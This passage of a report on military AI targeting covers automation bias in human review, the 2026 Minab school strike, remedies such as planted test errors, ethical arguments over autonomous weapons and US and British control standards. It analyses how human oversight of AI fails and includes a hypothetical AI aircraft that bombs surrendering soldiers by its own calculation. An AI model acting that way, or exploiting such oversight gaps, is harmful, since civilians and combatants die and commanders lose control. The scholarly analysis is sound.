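If Kahn and colleagues are right about the confidence levels, better reviewers would solve only part of the problem. Suppose commanders accept as a target anyone whom a program rates at least 80 percent likely to be a militant. Even if the ratings are accurate, up to a fifth of the people accepted could be civilians. A reviewer who follows the rule has made no mistake, because the commanders chose that error rate when they set the threshold.

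### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* reports 168 dead. Amnesty also found that guided weapons had hit 12 other structures in an adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

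The school had once been part of that compound, and US intelligence databases still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed that it had since gained its own walls, entrances and playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old label remained.

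Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though planners had probably prepared many of them earlier.

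Palantir, Maven's main contractor, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when. Neither statement contradicts the officials' account. Software can work as intended even if its users expect it to perform a check that nobody built into it.

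The Washington Post reported that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the war, but it isn't known whether Maven put the school on a list or only displayed an entry that people had made. No published evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack the school. The same database error could have killed people without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after outdated databases and maps failed to show where it was.

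If the officials are right, the Minab strike was an error of omission, because the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of this kind. A more attentive reviewer might not have prevented the strike, because anyone who checked the target only against the main database would have found no discrepancy.

In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, officials told The Straits Times that the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, although the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Draft defence bills in both houses contained provisions meant to force its release.

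At a congressional human rights commission hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and she doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a mistake before it did harm. Her testimony is an expert's judgement, but it fits the accounts of Minab and the Patriot shootdowns well.

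### Training and better displays

Training is the most common remedy, and the West Point results are the best military evidence for it. However, Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people trust it too much. Neither study assigned people to training at random, so their results don't establish which lessons work. Practice with a system deliberately made to fail seems promising because it shows trainees what failure looks like, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included it.

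Training also assumes that the system stays the same. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can learn how far to rely on a system only if they know how well it normally performs, which is harder to know for AI agents whose behaviour changes in service.

A display can help by showing how confident the software is, how old its data are and what it will do next. Endsley recommends that displays make clear what the automation is doing, why, and whether it is near its limits. Some evidence suggests that such information influences trained people. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested, whereas civilians barely distinguished between the two.

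But this didn't necessarily make the cadets more accurate, because the experimenters had randomized whether the advice was right, regardless of its label. A confidence score can mislead in the same way, as it did in the Air Force's missile-recognition program. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get people to check the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. At Minab, the date of the last confirmed image might have been more useful than any confidence score.

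### Minimum review times and limits on volume

A minimum review time would stop an officer from approving a strike in 20 seconds, but none of the studies described here tested one. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. The U.S. Air Force noted in its 2015 study that decision aids can slow people's decisions, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. Extra minutes help only if the reviewer has something else to consult, such as a recent photograph or an analyst who knows the area, and they aren't available when a missile is a minute away.

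Minimum review times also limit volume. If each decision takes at least ten minutes, a cell of 20 people can make at most 120 an hour, far below the 1,000 that US Army leaders want from their units. Commanders could also set a daily limit on recommendations, which would directly cap N in the formula. No experiment has measured how many errors such a limit would prevent in war. But an army that reviews fewer targets will strike fewer, and some of the delayed ones will escape or attack first. A limit makes most sense for buildings and other fixed sites, because they will still be there the next day.

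Clear rules also help to prevent mistakes. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which examines three cases, finds that organisations can reduce automation bias but that accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress. It recommends that organisations regularly review their policies as the technology changes.

### Automated checks and planted errors

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence. A source quoted by Bloomberg said Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies people may have missed.

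Such tools could plausibly have caught the error at Minab by comparing the old label with newer images. Their value depends on using independent data, because a second program that reads the same outdated database will repeat its mistakes. They also give staff another reason to assume that the software will warn them, and officials blamed that assumption for the strike. If the new check catches 70 percent of bad targets, and reviewers relax so much that they catch 10 percent of the rest instead of 60, together they catch 73 percent. That is better than the 60 percent reviewers would catch alone, but well below the 88 percent the two would catch if reviewers stayed as careful as before.

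Armed forces could measure how attentive their reviewers are by planting errors. Airport security services already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. A targeting cell could mix known mistakes into its recommendations, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a weapon. If reviewers caught 10 of 50, their commander would know that c, the share of errors they catch, was around 20 percent and could reduce the number of recommendations or add staff. The planted errors would have to include outdated records as well as mislabelled vehicles, since reviewers who are good at spotting a mislabelled bus could still approve a strike on a school that an old record lists as a military site.

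## The arguments for and against human control over force

People who supervise capable machines miss many of the machines' mistakes, which raises the question of why armed forces should keep people in control. Supporters of human control mainly argue that machines cannot follow the law of war, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what machines do, that killing by machine violates human dignity, and that autonomous weapons make war and repression easier. Opponents argue that a side that insists on human control will lose to one that does not.

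The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, first demanded a ban on autonomous weapons. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* reports that the campaign's focus has since shifted to "meaningful human control", and describes this as a change of wording more than of strategy. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, reports that 42 states advocated the same standard in September 2025. The United States asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and *Warfare* lists it with Russia, Israel, Britain and South Korea among the states that did not join early calls for a ban. The ICRC takes a middle position, recommending since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and restrict the rest.

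### Whether machines can follow the law

The legal argument runs as follows:

1. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would do them excessive harm.
2. Recognising such attacks takes judgement about people, their intentions and the military situation.
3. Machines lack this judgement.
4. Therefore, armed forces may not let machines choose whom to attack.

In his 2016 article *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives examples of the judgement involved. A weapon has to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella. It must also account for men in some regions who carry rifles as a matter of honour, children who climb on old tanks in playgrounds, and badly wounded soldiers lying alone who may look just like soldiers waiting in ambush. The law protects a wounded soldier even if he has had no chance to surrender. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the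 civilian harm an attacker may accept depends on how much the attack would help, whether another chance will come and what other means are available.

Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level general intelligence. His doubt is less persuasive now that general AI models can discuss cases like these fluently. But discussing a case well is much easier than deciding correctly from a drone's blurred video, and no public test has shown that a weapon can do that.

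Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that critics are wrong to expect perfection from robots, which only have to be better than soldiers. He says a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no anger or fear. It can also combine information from many sensors quickly, and it need not distort new evidence to fit earlier expectations.

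Arkin also cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking noncombatants or damaging Iraqi property. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous robotic weapons could reduce civilian casualties*, Arkin writes that there may be a "moral imperative" to use robots if they can do better.

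The survey is good evidence that the human standard is low, but it doesn't show that a machine can meet it. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the problems that engineers still have to solve. He also argues that a robot can wait for a surer identification because nobody aboard will die if it waits too long. This is one of his best points, but it has little to do with autonomy, because it is also true of a robot that a soldier steers from a bunker.

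Sparrow concedes to Arkin that machines might identify targets more reliably than people in submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on tanks within a marked area. He does not expect this in towns for the foreseeable future. He also rejects the suggestion that a robot could ask a person for help with hard cases, because he thinks a machine that cannot judge reliably cannot tell when its judgement is unreliable. That seems too strong. A robot could follow a simple rule without any moral reasoning, such as asking whenever it detects a person within 100 metres of the target. It would need a working link and good sensors, but these are practical problems.

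One version of the legal argument does not depend on how well machines perform. The philosopher Peter Asaro co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he seeks a legal basis for a ban and argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. If he is right, a machine that struck only lawful targets would still fall short of the law. The treaty text leaves room for doubt. It places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, but an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has also decided upon an attack.

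### Who answers for what a machine does

A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, builds the best-known argument against autonomous weapons on this idea:

1. Killing in war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, the programmer, the commander and the machine each have a good excuse.
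3. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons.

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft directed by AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it may, for instance, have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A soldier who did this would face trial for a war crime.

The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they cannot predict everything a system will do once it learns from experience. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way people took seriously. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

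Sparrow thinks that the families of dead soldiers are owed an explanation from someone who can answer for the decision, and that an army that cannot offer one treats its enemies "like vermin". His argument concerns a future machine too independent to be a tool and too limited to be a moral agent. His closest human comparison is child soldiers. He does not apply the argument to the autonomous weapons of 2007, which he compares to artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

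Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that whoever sends an unready machine into battle is responsible for what it does. They support this with the comparison to child soldiers that Robert Sparrow had used to argue against autonomous weapons. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, armed abducted children and is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. The children's lack of judgement makes his guilt clearer, because nobody should have given them weapons. Someone who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is negligent for the same reason.

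Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand stated loads and weather, and if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody may be to blame. They call the required degree of reliability a "tolerance level". A regulator could in principle set a tolerance level that allows a weapon to attack one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. If the engineers and commanders had done their jobs, nobody would be to blame for those deaths, though someone might still owe compensation. Soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which no court would convict them.

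Other scholars assign responsibility within the armed forces. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* spreads it along the chain of command. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees to answer for whatever the robots do. That would give the families someone to hold to account, and the person's consent removes some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow. But it would still mean punishing that person for a choice they could not control.

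Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because a machine without intentions commits no crime. Prosecutors would instead have to show that launching the weapon was reckless. They could do this if, for example, tests had shown that the weapon often failed to recognise surrender, but they would struggle to if nobody had expected its behaviour.

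Responsibility can also be hard to assign when people approve every strike, as it was after the Minab school strike. The Cove describes an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI. Under Australian law, the officer must answer for a recommendation they did not produce or review. Sparrow foresaw this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a pilot who relies on a computer to label targets is still responsible if the label is wrong. His argument therefore supports giving people the time and information to judge a strike, as well as the power to approve it.

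### Dignity

The argument from dignity does not depend on how often machines make mistakes:

1. Even in war, killing must respect the victim as a person.
2. This respect requires that someone who understands what a death means decides to cause it.
3. Machines do not understand this.
4. Therefore, letting a machine decide whom to kill is wrong, however accurate it is.

Asaro writes, in a passage quoted by *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have life and death powers over people. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce their targets to data points.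 The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) reports that some states in the UN weapons talks have adopted Heyns's reasoning.

Sparrow traces the idea to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at that individual as a subject. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, nobody seems to have made a decision about the individual who dies.

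But the same is true of weapons that armies have used for decades. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. It adds that sending machines instead of soldiers would be consistent with respect if an army could expect to kill fewer civilians that way.

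Sparrow accepts much of the comparison with older weapons and rests his objection on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no pain, yet it is a war crime because people understand it as an expression of contempt. He cites a survey showing strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill, and concludes that using them would express contempt too. His argument therefore depends on public opinion, which can change. People might also answer differently if they were told that the robot would kill fewer civilians.

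The argument from dignity is more persuasive when it includes the possibility of mercy. Some soldiers will not shoot an enemy who is washing in a river, even though the law allows it. A machine would spare him only if someone had programmed it to. Arkin cites an American study from the Second World War in which only 15 percent of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80 percent had had the chance. Historians dispute that study, and Arkin presents it as evidence of how hard it is to make people fight. It could also be evidence that human armies spare many people they could lawfully kill.

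The argument from dignity applies only to weapons that kill people. It is not an objection to an autonomous drone that hunts unmanned radars, which is one reason the ICRC's proposed ban singles out weapons that target people.

### Speed and jamming

The main military argument against human control is that it takes time and needs a radio link:

1. Some fights move faster than people can decide, and an enemy can cut the link between people and their weapons.
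2. A weapon that has to wait for approval will then act late or not at all.
3. A side whose weapons do not have to wait will beat one whose weapons do.
4. Therefore, no armed force can afford to insist on human approval.

Opponents of autonomous weapons have made some of the clearest statements of this argument. Sparrow noted in 2007 that as soon as one country can field weapons without human oversight, every other country has a strong incentive to follow. In 2016 he added that submarines have to keep radio silence to avoid detection, and that military communication satellites would be among the first targets in a war between major powers. CRIN, a children's rights network, quoted Heyns as saying that states find the technology attractive because people often decide much more slowly than robots.

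The best reply is that force nobody controls can defeat its own purpose. A Patriot battery that shoots down a friendly jet weakens its own side, however quickly it reacts. Arkin points out that the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968, damaged public opinion and in turn the troops' morale. Machines could do similar damage faster, and *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists failures that spread at machine speed among the military objections to such weapons.

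Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, accept that human involvement may cause delay, but argue that the delay lets people judge proportionality and risk to bystanders more accurately. They work at the US National Defense University and write in a personal capacity. They offer no measurements to support this argument, and extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check.

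Whether human approval is worth the delay depends on the war. Suppose that requiring approval lets ten of every 100 targets escape but prevents two strikes on civilians or friendly troops. If an army is about to lose a city, ten escaped tanks may do it more harm than two such strikes. But when an army is occupying a province, two strikes on civilians may create more enemies than hitting the other 90 targets removes.

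The third premise is also too general. Speed and jamming matter most against incoming missiles and in the last seconds of a drone attack, where armed forces have already delegated the most to machines. Waiting for approval does little harm when the target is a bridge or a headquarters. Jamming also cannot undo the limits that people set before launch.

Simpson and Müller also doubt that states will inevitably adopt any weapon their rivals have. Their example is the 1997 treaty in which most states agreed to give up anti-personnel landmines, even though the mines were useful to them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. The example has also become weaker since Simpson and Müller wrote, because in 2025 five European countries near Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they would leave. Fear of invasion can evidently outweigh a humanitarian commitment,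 as one would expect from the argument from speed.

### Easier wars and easier repression

A final argument for human control concerns what governments will do with armies that need fewer people:

1. Leaders avoid some wars and some crackdowns because they need many people to carry them out, and those people may die or refuse.
2. Autonomous weapons reduce this need, and can also react to each other before leaders have time to intervene.
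3. Therefore, such weapons make wars easier to start, quicker to escalate, and force easier to turn on a population.

Sparrow argues that a government that can attack without risking its troops will go to war more readily and use unmanned aircraft more aggressively in peacetime. He acknowledges that this also applies to remotely piloted drones. Supporters of autonomy cite nearly the same facts as an advantage. The benefits Arkin and Sukhatme list include fewer friendly casualties and less need for conscription, which they call a "politically indelicate issue".

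Arkin and Sukhatme's reply is strong but incomplete. Saving soldiers' lives is good, and nobody objects to body armour on the grounds that it makes war less frightening for leaders. More precise strikes would also spare civilians once a war had begun. Cheap, low-risk force might even let a government stop a massacre abroad for which it would never risk its own soldiers. But if governments start wars more readily, some of those wars could easily be bad ones, and the reply doesn't address the concerns about escalation and repression.

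Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. If one country's patrol drones fired on an intruder and the other country's drones returned fire within two seconds, the two sides could exchange dozens of attacks before any minister knew about the first. There is no public record of a war that began this way, so the evidence comes from analogies. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash in American share prices that largely reversed itself within about half an hour. No one has the authority to halt two armies at once in the way that a stock exchange can halt trading.

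Heyns (2013) warned in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that states could use lethal robots to suppress domestic enemies, break up demonstrations and terrorise the population. Arkin and Sukhatme share the concern about domestic policing. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders to carry out such repression. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

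Soldiers have also obeyed many orders to massacre civilians. Arkin lists revenge, ethnic hatred and the pleasure of power among the reasons why people kill civilians, and notes that current AI has none of these motives. But the person commanding a robot may have them, and the robot can carry out an order to kill civilians without sharing them.

Requiring a person to approve each strike would do little to prevent repression. A ruler with 10,000 armed robots might need only a few hundred loyal operators to approve their attacks, and finding them is much easier than keeping a whole army loyal. The risk of repression is therefore a stronger argument for limiting how many armed machines a small group can command, and for restricting or banning police possession of them, than for keeping a human in the loop.

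### A weapon that breaks the law half as often

It would be hard to show that a new weapon makes half as many unlawful strikes as trained soldiers do in the same conditions, for example 5 in every 1,000 instead of 10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers would need about 4,700 strikes by soldiers and 4,700 by the weapon. People would also have to decide whether each strike was lawful. But suppose that tests did show this difference.

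The result refutes the claim that machines cannot follow the rules well enough, at least in the conditions tested. Sparrow would object that the standard for protecting civilians is perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians cannot excuse it by saying that others typically kill three. That is a good point about blaming a person who could have done better, but an army choosing between two imperfect forces faces a different question. Simpson and Müller compare the choice to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers have reason to want it if it makes them less likely to drown.

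Simpson and Müller argue that an autonomous weapon may be used only if it exposes the other side's noncombatants to less risk than an all-human army would, and to as little risk as technology allows. They also think that precautions must be justifiable to each person at risk, so lowering the average risk is not enough. Suppose that soldiers expose each of 10,000 people to a 1 in 1,000 risk of unlawful death, which means ten expected deaths. The weapon cuts the risk to 1 in 3,000 for 9,000 villagers, but it mistakes long sticks for rifles and raises the risk to 1 in 500 for 1,000 herders. Expected deaths fall to five, but the herders face twice the risk they faced from soldiers and have good reason to object.

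Asaro's claim that the law itself requires human judgement survives the test, because it was never about error rates.

The responsibility argument becomes weaker but still applies, because someone has to answer for the five unlawful strikes that remain in every 1,000. Since the rate is known, the regulator who approved the weapon and the commander who launched it both accepted a definite risk and can be asked to justify it. This would satisfy Simpson and Müller, but it would not satisfy Sparrow if one of the five was a deliberate attack on surrendering soldiers, because no person chose it.

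The result does not refute the dignity argument, because its supporters would reject even a weapon that made no mistakes. But it makes their position harder to defend, because they have to accept five more unlawful strikes in every 1,000 so that people make the decisions, and some of the victims' families might object. Sparrow's version is more vulnerable because it relies on public hostility, which could fade once people learned of the result. The test also counts only unlawful strikes, so it omits people whom a soldier would have spared and the machine lawfully killed.

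Halving a weapon's error rate strengthens the case for speed because it reduces the damage that opponents say outweighs the time saved by giving up control. Opponents can still argue, with good reason, that identical machines tend to err together, so five errors could all hit the same ally in one afternoon.

The tests also don't address the arguments about war and repression, and the better weapon could make both problems worse. If its good record leads governments to strike three times as often, 1,000 strikes become 3,000, and unlawful strikes rise from 10 to 15. The testers measured the weapon in the hands of an army that was trying to obey the law. If a government that isn't trying to obey the law enters protesters as targets, a more accurate weapon will hit more of them.

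## What counts as human control in law and policy

Nearly every government in the debate accepts that people should keep some control over the use of force, but governments disagree about what counts as control. People can exercise control when they design a weapon, decide to launch it, stop it during an attack, or answer for the result afterwards. The main standards give these moments different weight, so a weapon can meet one standard but not another.

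### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and its supporters have never agreed on one definition. *Meaningful Human Command* draws on two earlier reviews to list four elements that most versions share:

- Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon.
- They can change its task, switch it off or block a particular attack, and they have time to understand the situation first.
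- The weapon behaves predictably and reliably, and extensive tests have confirmed this.
- A system of accountability covers the weapon from design to retirement.

The requirement that operators have time to intervene is the hardest to meet. On a strict reading, a Phalanx crew has no meaningful control in automatic mode, because it has only seconds to stop the gun. Supporters could reasonably answer that the crew exercises control earlier, when it turns that mode on, but they would then have to give up the idea that control always requires a real chance to intervene.

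The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account in 2018, adapting a theory of moral responsibility from the debate about free will. One of their two conditions, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A drone ordered to hit supply trucks meets this condition if it spares a truck that has started carrying wounded soldiers, but not if it reacts only to the truck's outline.

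Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to watch the attack. An unsupervised weapon that hunts warships in an otherwise empty sea could meet both. An officer who approves strikes in 20 seconds without understanding the software could fail the tracing condition. The two conditions fit the evidence on automation bias better than a rule that only requires someone to press a button, but compliance with them is hard to measure. Testers can check whether a drone recognises a red cross, but they can't list every reason a decent commander might have for holding fire. An army could also name a responsible person for each weapon without making sure that the person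 understands it.

### Judgment and involvement

The American standard requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have argued at the UN talks in Geneva that judgment over force is different from control over a weapon. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever the software recommends a strike controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. An officer who studies an area for a day before launching a weapon that cannot be recalled may exercise a good deal of judgment.

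The problem with requiring "appropriate" levels of human judgment is that the word sets no fixed minimum. American officials say the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task, and in practice the Pentagon decides it.

Britain's standard, set out in a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts either real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The British standard is therefore about as flexible as the American one, though it is more explicit that setting the limits may be enough.

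According to *Meaningful Human Command*, the UN expert group had by 2025 replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the British term "context-appropriate", the American term "judgement" and the campaigners' term "control". Each side can read its own standard into the phrase, which probably helps diplomats agree on it but doesn't resolve their disagreement.

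### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and three colleagues argue for dropping the word "control" because it conflicts with the point of autonomy. An army gains little from an autonomous machine that it has to direct constantly. Direct control also needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the machine's speed. They propose treating the machine like a subordinate under mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry out the mission.

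In their fictional example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, from fast and exposed to slow and hidden. The commander picks the middle one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's purpose was to save the soldier, and the commander approves the detour while it is under way.

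Hepworth and colleagues compare this to the initiative a good human subordinate would show. That seems right for an ambulance. But suppose an armed drone loses its link just as a tank leaves the area where the drone may attack. Chasing the tank might serve the commander's purpose as well as the detour served the soldier. If the drone then hits a farm vehicle outside the boundary, approving the decision afterwards does not help the farmer. A commander using this model for weapons would need to specify some limits that the machine may never relax, and the ambulance example shows a limit being relaxed.

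The proposal would also hold the whole unit accountable, because a machine's deployment always follows from a chain of human decisions. Identifying the people in that chain doesn't settle who deserves blame, which is Sparrow's concern.

| Standard | In design | At authorisation | During the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, common elements | Predictable, tested weapon | Trained and informed operator | Means and time to intervene | Accountability over the weapon's whole life |
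| Tracking and tracing | Weapon can respond to its users' moral reasons | Someone understands what the weapon may do | Weapon responds to new facts, with or without a supervisor | Someone can fairly answer for the outcome |
| US "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Testing and senior review | Commander's judgment under the law of war | Weapon stops or asks if it cannot keep within its limits | Operator and chain of command answer |
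| British "context-appropriate human involvement" | Depends on context | Setting limits may be enough | Supervision in some contexts | People remain responsible |
| Meaningful human command | Training and certification for the mission | Commander's intent, limits and accepted risk | Machine adapts and reports | The unit answers as a whole |

### How Directive 3000.09 works

Directive 3000.09 sets the procedure for applying the US Department of Defense's standard. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer, must approve at both stages. The third approval comes from the head of research before development and from the head of purchasing before troops receive the weapon.

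Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions cover only weapons aimed at "materiel", meaning objects. A supervised sentry gun that selected people approaching a base as targets would still need senior review. Developers who claim an exemption must document it before development and again before fielding.

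Tests must give the department "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand its display, and they must have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Lawyers check the weapon against the law of war, and the armed services certify that operators have been trained to use it.

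Approval covers a particular use. A weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an unofficial copy of the text, also bars the senior commanders who run operations from using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways that take it outside its exemption without senior approval.

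This rule suits a missile that stays the same for ten years better than a drone whose software changes every week. Someone has to judge whether each update is a substantial change, and fifty small updates could together produce a very different weapon without any of them triggering a review.

The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a statement from its release quoted by Breaking Defense. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review, though not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need", which is when the temptation to field an untested weapon is greatest. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole.

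Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the Pentagon's review is. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it, and Breaking Defense (2023) found it still unclear whether any had. Either no proposed weapon had needed the review, or officials had waived it. The directive may have discouraged poor proposals before they reached a senior official, but the public record can't show this.

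### Policy on paper and in practice

Pentagon officials often describe their policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such requirement, as CSIS had pointed out years earlier. The official may have been describing current practice, which can change without any change to the rules.

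NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes unpublished targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. In a chapter about the future, the department's planners anticipate systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and they accept that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also warn of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and call for ethical guidelines, but do not supply any. The chapter does not authorise any particular weapon.

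In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 current AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

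Ten projects cannot represent three hundred, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo and, unlike the directive, are not binding. Still, the American standard depends more on testing and training than on approval of each strike, so a shortage of people to oversee that work weakens control even if the rules stay the same.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping it "robust, steerable, controllable". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as a shift from cautious governance to speed, because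 it also cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject.

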